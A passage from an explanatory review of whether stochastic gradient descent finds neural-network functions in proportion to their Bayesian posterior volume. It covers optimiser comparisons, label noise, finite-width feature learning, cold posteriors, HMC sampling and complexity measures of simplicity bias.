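| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

All of these methods produced probabilities that correlated well with the posterior, but their test errors ranged from 1.02% to 2.67%. That difference would matter a great deal to an engineer, and it is much larger than the difference between SGD and the posterior in the main experiment. It is small only compared with the 50% error expected from guessing.

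The function probabilities help explain the pattern. Quadrupling Adam's learning rate for batches of 512 images brought the probabilities of the most common functions close to those for batches of 128, and the test errors became similar too. The rarer functions matched less well, but they contribute little to the average error. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions at the same batch size, as did Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128.

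With squared-error loss, larger batches lowered test error because training ended more often at a few functions that were already likely. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the effect of batch size depends on the loss as well as on the amount of randomness in the updates.

Training for longer reduced the scatter around the posterior with cross-entropy loss. It also lowered the test error for all four optimisers in the table, though only slightly for RMSprop and Adadelta. The choice of optimiser mattered more than the extra training.

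The two methods' results also became more similar with more training data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, Adam's test error fell from 6.65% to 3.33%, 2.20% and 0.89%, and its correlation with the posterior became much tighter. In a similar comparison using Adagrad and squared-error loss, functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of Adagrad's probability at 1,000 images, but the overlap was nearly complete for the larger training sets.

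Part of this improvement may come from the counting method, because more data concentrates the probability on fewer functions, so the same number of samples covers more of it. Training set size also matters in the 2026 measurements by Pakman and colleagues, who counted the networks that fit the training data at each level of test accuracy.

### Randomising a fifth of the labels

The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. They used squared-error loss, 50 test images and 100,000 training runs. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior sample but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

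With noisy training labels, the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the posterior. With correct training labels, the average errors on the same 50 images were 2.64% and 3.22%, respectively. Label noise therefore took SGD from making slightly fewer errors than the posterior to making more than twice as many. A shortage of samples cannot explain this change, because average error can be estimated even if no function is sampled twice.

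Mingard and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker bias in the posterior. There are far more functions with many errors than with few, so those with few errors dominate only if, as errors increase, the probability of each function falls faster than the number of functions rises. This happens on clean data, where posterior probabilities estimated by expectation propagation span hundreds of orders of magnitude. With noisy labels the estimated probabilities fall more slowly, and they say that a huge number of functions with larger errors will then dominate both the posterior and SGD.

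Their own sampling result fits the second half of that statement better than the first. About 24,300 training runs ended at the shared functions, so there are at most that many of them, yet they hold 99.3% of the posterior sample. Since there are about 10¹⁵ ways to label 50 images, the posterior was still highly concentrated, while SGD's sample was spread out. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the one based on expectation propagation uses a different likelihood and 100 test images, and expectation propagation is known to be unreliable for complex functions. Even so, a weak bias in the posterior does not look like a complete explanation.

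A weaker bias would make other influences on training easier to see. But influences unrelated to volume would make some rare functions more likely and others less likely, and across many functions these changes should mostly cancel out. Only an influence that systematically favours rare functions would move three quarters of the runs to functions absent from the posterior sample.

The experiment does not identify the source of that push. It may come from the stopping rule, which ends training as soon as the network fits the last mislabelled image, perhaps only barely. In the two-weight example, stopping early also gave too much probability to a function with a small volume. Training the noisy networks for longer would test this explanation. Another possible source is the Gaussian process, which may be a poor estimate of a finite network's posterior when the labels are noisy. In that case,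 SGD might match the network's true posterior better than it matches the Gaussian process estimate. Sampling the posterior of a finite network would test this.

The failure matters beyond this dataset because real data often contain wrong or ambiguous labels. The clean comparisons used tasks on which a network could reach a test error of a few per cent, and the bias towards a small set of functions is strongest on such tasks.

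### Why training might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues offer three informal explanations for the agreement. None is a proof, and the label-noise result bears on each of them differently.

Their main argument is that when functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of their basins of attraction should roughly track those volumes. This correctly predicts weaker agreement when the volumes differ less, but it does not explain why the error is towards rare functions. Mingard and colleagues mention another test of the argument, which uses networks with certain other activation functions. These networks lose their bias towards simple functions when they are deep and their random weights are large enough, and the agreement should then weaken too.

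The next explanation comes from statistical physics. Gradient descent with a small amount of uniform random noise follows a Langevin equation, which also describes a particle moving downhill while molecules jostle it:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

Here L is the loss, T sets the strength of the noise and dW is a random increment. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of the weights eventually settles to a density proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$. Functions that fit equally well then occur in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy, as in a Bayesian posterior.

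SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD does not converge to exactly this distribution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) accepts that a Langevin version of SGD samples from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. It judges exact Bayesian sampling "likely false for real-world neural networks".

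The label-noise failure strengthens this objection. A process that had reached the posterior would match it for noisy labels as well as clean ones, so if the posterior estimate is right, SGD had not reached it in the noisy case. There is little reason to think it had in the clean case either, since training stopped at the first epoch with no errors. Scatter fell after 64 further epochs, which is consistent with a slow approach to a steady state but does not show that training would reach the posterior.

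Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a more recent version of this account. They model late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to reach. They argue that, with reasonable settings, SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions are accessible. A tempered posterior gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would. A later version of their abstract adds the condition that the steady state must exist. Their result does not directly explain the early agreement, because it concerns weights late in training, whereas Mingard and colleagues counted functions when networks first fit the training data perfectly.

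Mingard and colleagues prefer an analogy with evolution that needs no steady state. In 2014 Schaper and Louis described the "arrival of the frequent", in which evolution tends to find the structures that random mutation produces most often, because they appear first. For the folded shapes of RNA molecules, the chance that evolution reaches a shape is roughly proportional to the share of genetic sequences that produce it, and the shapes found in nature follow the same pattern. SGD with early stopping is similar in that training stops at the first function it reaches that fits the data.

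This analogy suits the experiments better than the Langevin account does, but SGD follows a gradient that depends on the training labels rather than mutating weights at random. Wrong labels change that gradient and may force the network to make many local exceptions before it fits the data. The functions that SGD finds first may then no longer be the frequent ones, and under 20% label noise most of them were not.

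The match is exact in one case, linear regression from Gaussian starting weights, where Matthews and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent samples from the posterior. For example, if the two-weight unit is trained with squared-error loss and a target of 1 for the input (1,0), gradient descent moves w₁ to exactly 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. A Bayesian who learned that w₁ was 1 would also keep the starting distribution for w₂. The proof extends to networks in the NTK's limit only with some adjustments, and the NTK's mismatch with the posterior on MNIST shows that those adjustments matter.

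### What agreement within a factor of ten means

A factor of ten is a small discrepancy if the possible probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The same functions appear at the top of both lists, which is strong evidence against the idea that a function's volume is unrelated to which of the fitting functions the optimiser finds.

The plots cover a much narrower range. With a million samples and a minimum count of ten, they can show only probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 1, so a factor of ten is a fifth of the visible scale. SGD was not measured over the other twenty-five orders of magnitude, down to the average function's probability of 10⁻³⁰. Any two accurate classifiers would also assign very low probabilities to functions with dozens of errors, so their accuracy explains much of the gap between the plotted probabilities and 10⁻³⁰.

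A close match on a logarithmic plot also does not guarantee similar behaviour overall. In the label-noise experiment, the shared functions had about a quarter of the total probability under SGD that they had under the posterior. If that shift were uniform, every shared function would still be well within a factor of ten of the diagonal, even though three quarters of the training runs had found other functions.

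The same tolerance limits what one can conclude about particular functions. If a function has a posterior probability of 5%, training could find it in anywhere from 0.5% to 50% of runs and still agree within a factor of ten. If one function is a hundred times more likely than another under the posterior, errors of a factor of ten in opposite directions would make training equally likely to produce either.

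## Whether the agreement holds for networks of finite width

The main comparisons used SGD runs from finite networks but the posterior of an infinitely wide one. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* objects that the approximation "requires infinite width and thus does not apply to practical networks", and Pakman and colleagues make the same objection. The mismatch matters because an infinitely wide network, in the limit that the Gaussian process describes, does not change its internal representations during training as practical networks do. Many researchers consider this change, called feature learning, central to the success of deep learning.

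The Gaussian process may therefore give the wrong posterior for a finite network, and SGD may not follow the correct posterior. One experiment, the seven-input test, did not rely on the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues instead compared SGD with a posterior sampled directly from the weights of a tiny finite network, and still found rough agreement.

### Why representations stay fixed in the limit

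Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, work with a network that has one hidden layer of N units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Unit i has incoming weights $w_i$, an outgoing weight $a_i$ and an activation function φ. The network's representation of an input x is the list of values $\phi(w_i \cdot x)$, so it can change only if the incoming weights change.

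In the full posterior, every unit's weights depend on those of all the others. Göring, Nam and colleagues simplify this by letting each unit respond to the average behaviour of the rest. The posterior for a single unit then satisfies

$$-\ln p(w,a) = \text{prior terms} + \frac{a^2\,\Sigma(w)}{2\kappa^2 N} - \frac{a\,R(w)}{\kappa^2\sqrt{N}} + \text{const.}$$

Here Σ(w) is the unit's average squared activity, and R(w) measures how well its activity matches the part of the targets that the other units do not fit. A larger constant κ² means that the likelihood penalizes error less. As N grows, both data terms shrink to zero and only the prior terms remain, so in the limit each unit's weights have the same distribution after training as before.

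The network can still learn because many small shifts add up. The last term shifts the average contribution of each unit by an amount proportional to 1/√N. With 10,000 units, each contribution shifts by about a hundredth of some fixed amount, so the sum shifts by about 100 times that amount. Dividing by √N, which is also 100, leaves the output changed by about the fixed amount. The kernel, however, depends on the average of $\phi(w_i \cdot x)\,\phi(w_i \cdot x')$ over all units. Because each unit changes very little, so does this average, and the network's measure of similarity between any two inputs stays nearly the same after training.

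The width a network needs for the agreement to hold depends on the amount of data. According to *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025), the distances between representations stay fixed at infinite width but change when width is proportional to the number of training examples. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes feature learning at that width as limited and equivalent to using a kernel with the best regularisation. Stronger feature learning is possible when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

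The main MNIST network had about ten training examples per unit in each hidden layer, but also about 1.85 million weights, or 185 per example. These theories would predict some feature learning, but not the strongest kind. That prediction is only rough, because the theories describe simplified networks in the limit of large size.

### Feature learning within the posterior

Feature learning does not by itself contradict the volume hypothesis. With a 0-1 likelihood, the posterior ranks the functions that fit the training data by their prior volume, whatever the network's width. If a finite network's posterior favours functions that are unlikely under the Gaussian process, the functions' prior volumes must differ between the two models.

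This disagreement is compatible with the close match that Valle Pérez and colleagues found on ten images, because their check covered labellings that occurred often enough to be counted. A fit to 10,000 labels is far rarer, and a Gaussian approximation is least reliable for rare events. An extreme example is a "network" that multiplies its input by two random weights, each with variance 1. For an input of 1, the output also has variance 1, but it lies more than five standard deviations from zero about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.00006% for a Gaussian with the same variance. Greater width pushes the discrepancy further into the tails, but the probability of fitting more labels can depend on those tails too.

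*Beyond NNGP* (2026) addresses finite width with large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events. Its calculations accurately describe finite networks, including their non-Gaussian tails and systematic departures from the Gaussian process, and they allow for feature learning even at infinite width.

Göring, Nam and colleagues found a large difference between finite and infinite width on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends only on whether an even or odd number of a few chosen input bits are on. They trained networks with 512 hidden units using Langevin dynamics with weight decay, which samples from the posterior if it runs long enough with small steps. Once the training set passed a critical size, the networks abruptly aligned with the target and their test error fell quickly, while the infinite-width model improved only gradually.

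With 100 examples, almost no unit was aligned with the target. With 1,000, a few units were strongly aligned, while most stayed near their starting state. Göring, Nam and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop: units that start slightly better aligned receive larger updates, and as they reduce the error, the signal to the other units weakens until weight decay dominates their updates. The training method was itself a posterior sampler, so a network can learn features without departing from Bayesian sampling. The experiment shows that the Gaussian process can be a poor substitute for the finite network's posterior, but it does not test whether ordinary SGD follows that posterior.

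### The reply that wide models already generalise

In the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that infinitely wide models cannot learn features and that this can matter in practice. They reply that such models could also memorise their training data, yet generalise nearly as well as trained networks. The models also reproduce the shape of the networks' learning curves and the advantage of convolutional architectures on images. They conclude that feature learning is unlikely to be the main reason networks generalise, although it may improve an existing bias.

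The reply works better for some tasks than for others. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with their own neural tangent kernels, which are also fixed. (Mingard and Louis co-wrote both papers.) On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 training examples. On two kinds of synthetic task, the networks had lower errors than their kernels after about 1,000 examples, and the errors were eventually orders of magnitude lower. One kind used "staircase" functions, whose more complex terms build on simpler ones, and the other used functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space.

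A fixed kernel does not explain most of the network's success on tasks like these. The direct comparisons with SGD could not have revealed this, because they used image, text and radar data on which the Gaussian process already did well. The synthetic tasks still do not show that SGD departs from the posterior of a finite-width network, because that posterior might also succeed on them, as it did on sparse parity.

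Göring, London and colleagues also found that the amount of feature learning is a poor indicator of how much it helps. A convolutional network's kernel changed in much the same way whether the CIFAR-10 labels were correct or shuffled. On the staircase task, the kernel changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones, but rescaling the network's output removed that difference without a corresponding change in test error. Showing that the MNIST networks had learned features would therefore not be enough to show that they found different functions from those the Gaussian process makes likely.

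### Cold posteriors

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods can sample a finite network's posterior without a Gaussian process. They take a long random walk through weight space, with rules that eventually make the time spent in each region proportional to its posterior probability. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum and small batches of data. They varied a temperature T in

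$$p_T(\theta|S) \propto \left[p(S|\theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}$$

At T = 1, this distribution is the ordinary posterior. Below 1, it is a cold posterior, which counts each training example 1/T times and raises the prior density to the power 1/T. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the weight settings with the highest posterior density, even if little volume surrounds them. If SGD behaved like a very cold posterior, volume would matter much less than the hypothesis requires.

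Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior at temperature T = 1 predicted worse than a single SGD network on both CIFAR-10 and IMDb film reviews. The SGD network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.22%. Lowering the temperature below 1/10 improved the posterior's predictions markedly, and at T = 1/10,000 they were better than SGD's. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2, but the SGD score there was the best test result from any epoch, which gives SGD an advantage.

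A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite result in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion across a landscape that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. The end of each path becomes a proposed sample, and an accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD.

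| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Langevin dynamics on small batches | HMC on the full training set |
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network | ResNet-20 with a different normalisation and smoother activations |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 50,000, randomly flipped and cropped | 40,960, unaltered |
| Film-review network | convolutional layers with an LSTM | the same |
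| Prior variance of the weights | 1 on both tasks | 1/5 on CIFAR-10, 1/40 on film reviews |
| Networks averaged for each prediction | 27 on CIFAR-10, 7 on film reviews | 720 on CIFAR-10, 1,200 on film reviews |
| Accuracy at T = 1 | below a single SGD network | above a single SGD network and an average of many |

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the advantage of cold posteriors to data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the likelihood includes, so a lower temperature may partly correct for the difference. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the advantage disappeared.

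Data augmentation cannot explain the film-review result, because neither group augmented the text. The groups used different samplers and priors for that task, and either could be responsible. Wenzel and colleagues' sampler agreed closely with HMC on small networks, but those networks had only ten units per layer. They also found that their prior was poor for ResNet-20, because a typical random draw put most images into the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10.

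Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer another explanation for the cold posterior effect. They argue that common priors imply far more label noise than carefully labelled datasets contain, and that cooling the posterior corrects this mismatch. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

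The effect is weaker evidence against the volume hypothesis than it may appear, because a poor result at T = 1 does not show that networks drawn from the 0-1 posterior would generalise poorly. Unlike the 0-1 posterior, a cross-entropy posterior at T = 1 can include networks that misclassify some training examples. Mingard and colleagues describe the 0-1 likelihood as a kind of low-temperature version of cross-entropy.

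These experiments also compare averages over many sampled networks with a single SGD network. Averaging usually improves accuracy, but the hypothesis is about how often individual networks express each function. A deep ensemble, which averages many SGD networks trained from different random starts, is a fairer comparison for HMC. If SGD sampled from the same posterior as HMC, the two averages would differ only by sampling error.

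Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged predictions of a deep ensemble differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The ensemble was about as close to HMC as a standard Langevin sampler was, and closer than variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. This suggests that the distribution of networks found by SGD resembles the posterior at finite width but does not equal it.

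The methods differed more on inputs unlike the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, deep ensembles were consistently more accurate than HMC, and at high intensities even a single SGD network was more accurate than HMC. If HMC sampled the posterior correctly, SGD matches the posterior less closely on such inputs. The function-counting experiments could not have detected this, because they included no inputs of this kind.

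### Whether the samplers cover the posterior

These results depend on whether HMC sampled the posterior correctly. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that MCMC methods give good samples after enough steps, but nobody can be sure a run was long enough. Izmailov and colleagues used a diagnostic called R̂, which compares the variation among several independent chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. For predicted probabilities on test inputs, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For the weights, most R̂ values were small, but some were very large.

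Lucius Bushnaq, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the poor mixing in weight space is the important problem. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains that produce similar predictions could still spend too little time in the largest regions. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jump quickly between basins and so give too much probability to small ones, which he expects to generalise poorly.

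The HMC ensembles generalised better than SGD on ordinary test data and worse only on corrupted images. This does not match his reason for suspicion, which is that they generalised worse than SGD, something he thinks correct Bayesian updating should never do. Bayesian prediction is best on average when the prior and likelihood describe how the data arose, but nothing guarantees that a model with a random-weight prior describes how corrupted images arose.

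The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. A correct HMC chain can jump often between basins and still spend the right amount of time in each. The chain is more likely to fail by getting stuck, and Izmailov and colleagues consider a single chain extremely unlikely to jump between isolated regions.

Still, Bushnaq is right that similar predictions do not prove coverage. If every chain missed the region that holds most of the posterior, the chains could still agree, with R̂ close to 1. But poor mixing in weight space does not prove that the sampling failed. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 1,024 units has more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ equivalent arrangements. A chain can visit almost none of these arrangements and still give every function the right probability.

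Work on simpler models gives another reason for caution, because it shows that training can depart from sampling by volume. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reviews models in which typical fitting solutions are isolated and far apart, so Monte Carlo samplers get trapped before reaching them. Successful learning algorithms instead find rare solutions in dense clusters. But this result concerns weight settings rather than functions, and the review measures the distance between settings by counting the weights that differ, which suits discrete weights better than the continuous ones in practical networks. The review also does not establish how often SGD departs from sampling by volume in practice.

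### What a decisive test would need

No experiment described here compares ordinary SGD with a reliable finite-width posterior, function by function, on a network larger than the seven-input one. A decisive test would use the same architecture for SGD and the posterior, define the prior by the distribution used to initialise training, and require every sampled network to fit the training labels. It would also count how often each function appears among the individual networks instead of averaging their predictions.

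The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sampler. On clean MNIST, the Gaussian process is already close to SGD, so a finite-width posterior could match SGD only slightly better. Sparse parity would be more informative because the two make different predictions there. Repeating the comparison at several widths would show whether the gap between them closes with increasing width, as the theory predicts. The test inputs should include some unlike the training data, since the HMC and SGD results diverged most on such inputs.

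The experimenters should also check the sampler in a way that does not rely on its own chains agreeing. On very small networks, they can compare it with direct sampling. On larger networks, they could draw a network's weights at random from the prior and use that network to label the training set. Its weights are then an exact draw from the 0-1 posterior given those labels. Over many such training sets, the sampler's networks should agree with the labelling network on test inputs as often as two independent posterior draws agree with each other.

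The same procedure can test SGD without a sampler. If SGD samples from the posterior, two networks trained separately on those labels should agree with each other, on average, exactly as often as each agrees with the labelling network. If the trained networks agreed with each other on 98% of test inputs but with the labelling network on only 95%, SGD would be producing some functions more often than their volume warrants. Equal rates would not prove that SGD's distribution matches the posterior. The test also covers only targets that random networks commonly express, which may be much simpler than the labels of real photographs.

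## Whether functions with large volume are simple

The usual view is that simple functions have the largest prior volumes. This is a claim about untrained networks, so researchers can test it by drawing random weights. It could be true even if SGD ignored volume, and showing that SGD follows the posterior exactly would not establish it. The test needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the network, because if "simple" only meant "often expressed by random weights", the claim would be true by definition.

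### Kolmogorov complexity and the limit on volume

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, it is the length in bits of the shortest program q that makes a chosen universal computer U, one that can run any program, print x:

$$K_U(x) = \min_q \{\, \ell(q) : U(q) = x \,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has a short program, but most strings do not. There are 2¹²⁸ strings of 128 bits and fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute K, the length of the shortest program, for every string, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

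Now suppose that coin flips choose the program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability that the computer prints x. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the longer programs for x raise this total by at most a constant factor, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P_U(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

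A random network resembles this arrangement, with the weights as the program and the architecture as the computer. But it is not a universal computer, and only the upper limit carries over. Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a version in 2018 for a wide class of computable maps, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}$ is a computable approximation to K, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

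The limit exists because a common output is easy to point to. Anyone who can describe the map can work out the probability of every function and give the common ones short codewords. A standard code uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so

$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + K(\text{map}) + O(1)$$

Describing a function with a probability of one in a thousand takes only about ten bits more than describing the map. Solving this relation for P(f) gives the limit P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, a is 1, and b is roughly the length of the map's description.

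The limit is useful only if that description is short compared with descriptions of typical functions. The map must also be nonlinear, have many outputs and many more inputs than outputs, and not produce mainly pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet these conditions, though they consider the last condition the least understood.

A function with a large volume must be simple, at least once we allow for the description of the map, but a simple function can have a tiny volume because the argument sets only an upper limit on volume. The limit also holds for a map with no bias. If each of the 2¹²⁸ functions on seven binary inputs had a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, none would exceed its limit, because no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that any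 map is biased.

Dingle and colleagues also found that a randomly drawn output usually has a probability close to the limit set by its complexity, on a logarithmic scale. This can be true even of an unbiased map, because nearly every draw is then a complex function, whose limit is already very low. It can also be true of a biased map that gives some simple functions probabilities far below their limits, since those functions may hardly ever be drawn. Only measurement can show whether a given network is biased and which simple functions it rarely expresses.

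### Complexity measures for short strings

Because nobody can compute K, experimenters use substitutes. The main one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from every earlier stretch of the string. If N(x) is the number of words and n the length of the string, then

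$$K_{LZ}(x) = \frac{\log_2 n}{2}\left[N(x) + N(x \text{ reversed})\right]$$

with the value log₂ n for a string of all zeros or all ones.

Four binary inputs have 16 possible combinations, so listing a function's outputs in numerical order of the inputs gives a string of 16 bits. The function that copies the last input bit gives 0101010101010101. The algorithm splits this string into three words: 0, 1 and the remaining bits, which form a single word because they only repeat what came before. Reading the string backwards also gives three words, so its score is 4 × 3 = 12. The irregular string 0110100010111001 splits into seven words (0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and 1). It also gives seven words backwards, so its score is 4 × 7 = 28.

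Writing out either string takes only 16 bits, so a score of 28 cannot be a literal description length, and the score is better used for ranking functions by complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that the measure stretches the upper end of the scale, but they are mostly interested in less complex strings.

Label entropy measures only how evenly a function divides its inputs between the two classes. If p is the fraction of inputs with label 1, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when all labels agree and 1 for an even split. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. For binary inputs, a close neighbour differs in one bit. Average sensitivity is a finer version of this ratio, the fraction of all single-bit changes that alter the label.

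The table also includes a third function, parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. On four inputs its string is 0110100110010110.

| Measure | Copy the last bit | Irregular string | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| Label entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Entropy and the critical sample ratio do not distinguish these functions. Lempel-Ziv complexity gives parity the same score as the irregular string, although a very short program can compute parity. It does better on longer strings, since each extra input bit doubles the length of the parity string but adds only a few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures correlate across the functions random networks produce, but differ in the regularities they can detect. They left open which measure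 best captures the regularity of real data.

### What random seven-input networks express

Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions expressed by their small ReLU network by how often each appeared in up to 10¹⁰ random draws. The probability of the function at rank r closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})}$$

with no adjustable constants. By this formula the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, whereas the average over all functions is 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Changing the distribution of the random weights had little effect on the curve. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as functions became more sensitive to changes in their inputs or needed longer logical expressions.

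This is clear evidence of bias, but the estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude is mostly extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ draws cover only the top ten orders. If the formula holds over the whole range, functions with a probability above 10⁻¹⁰ account for only about a fifth of all draws. The rest land on functions so rare that each would probably not appear twice in ten billion draws. So a typical random network does not express a very simple function, even though each very simple function is far more likely than each complex one.

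Sampling also tends to miss simple functions with small volumes. A function with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly not appear in 10¹⁰ draws. Finding such a function requires choosing a simple function in advance and checking whether it appears among the draws.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for networks with five binary inputs. The string 1001 repeated eight times did not appear in 10⁸ random draws. This function outputs 1 when the last two input bits are equal and ignores the other three. By the formula above, its Lempel-Ziv complexity is 20, the same as for 0011 repeated eight times, which copies one input bit. Its absence shows that the network is not strongly biased towards the function, but not that it is biased against it. There are 2³² functions on five inputs, and a function with ten times the average probability would still have about a 79% chance of never appearing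 in 10⁸ draws.

Mingard and colleagues cite a result that explains why functions far below the limit make up little of the total probability. The further an output falls below the limit, the simpler the inputs that produce it must be. For a network, these inputs are the weights. Most weight settings are irregular, so few can produce these functions. The result strictly applies to maps with discrete inputs, but rounding the weights to a fixed number of digits extends it to networks.

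### What has been proved about balance and sensitivity

Some of this bias can be proved. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) begins with a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n binary inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a threshold term, the perceptron always labels the all-zeros string 0, so the number of input strings it labels 1 can be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Under weak conditions on the distribution of the weights, each of these 2ⁿ values is equally likely.

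With seven binary inputs, the function that outputs 0 everywhere has a probability of 1/128. The functions that output 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 input combinations together also have a probability of 1/128. There should be many of these balanced functions, so on average each is much less likely than the constant function. Adding a threshold term strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions, and so does adding ReLU layers, though the proof for layers assumes infinite width.

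Label entropy is a weak measure of simplicity, and the theorem alone doesn't rule out that the network is biased only towards functions that give most inputs the same label. Two other results make that unlikely. Mingard and colleagues report that, among balanced functions, which output equally many 0s and 1s, the alternating string 0101… is much more common than average. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks only on balanced target functions and found that test error still rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

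A different theorem concerns sensitivity. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, consider wide random ReLU networks that classify strings of n bits. For any given string, they prove that the nearest string with a different label is, on average, at least this many bit flips away:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

The formula gives 4.8 flips for 1,000 bits and 13.1 for 10,000. Under a function chosen uniformly at random, a string would nearly always have a differently labelled string one flip away. For seven bits, the formula gives 0.76. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the seven-input experiments, because two different strings are always at least one flip apart.

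De Palma and colleagues say that their results settle the conjecture that random deep networks are biased towards simple functions. This is fair if simplicity means stability under small changes to the input, but a function can be stable without having a short description, and vice versa. Parity has a short description, but flipping any one input bit changes its label. A function that gives arbitrary labels to many widely separated clusters of inputs would be stable within each cluster but need a long description.

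### Image classifiers

Photographs have no natural order, so Lempel-Ziv complexity is a poor measure of how complex a list of their labels is. The theoretical limit is also harder to apply, because a description of the map from weights to labels has to include the images, and 10,000 images take far more bits to describe than 10,000 two-class labels. The limit can still apply to the length of the shortest description of the labels given the images, but no simple compression of the label string measures that length.

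Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio instead. They drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded the labels each gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and estimated the probability of each set of labels with a Gaussian process. The more probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios. For images, however, this ratio is measured by testing the network on slightly altered copies, so it depends on how the network labels inputs other than the 1,000 images that define the function. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that image tasks lack an easily calculated measure of complexity that is independent of the network.

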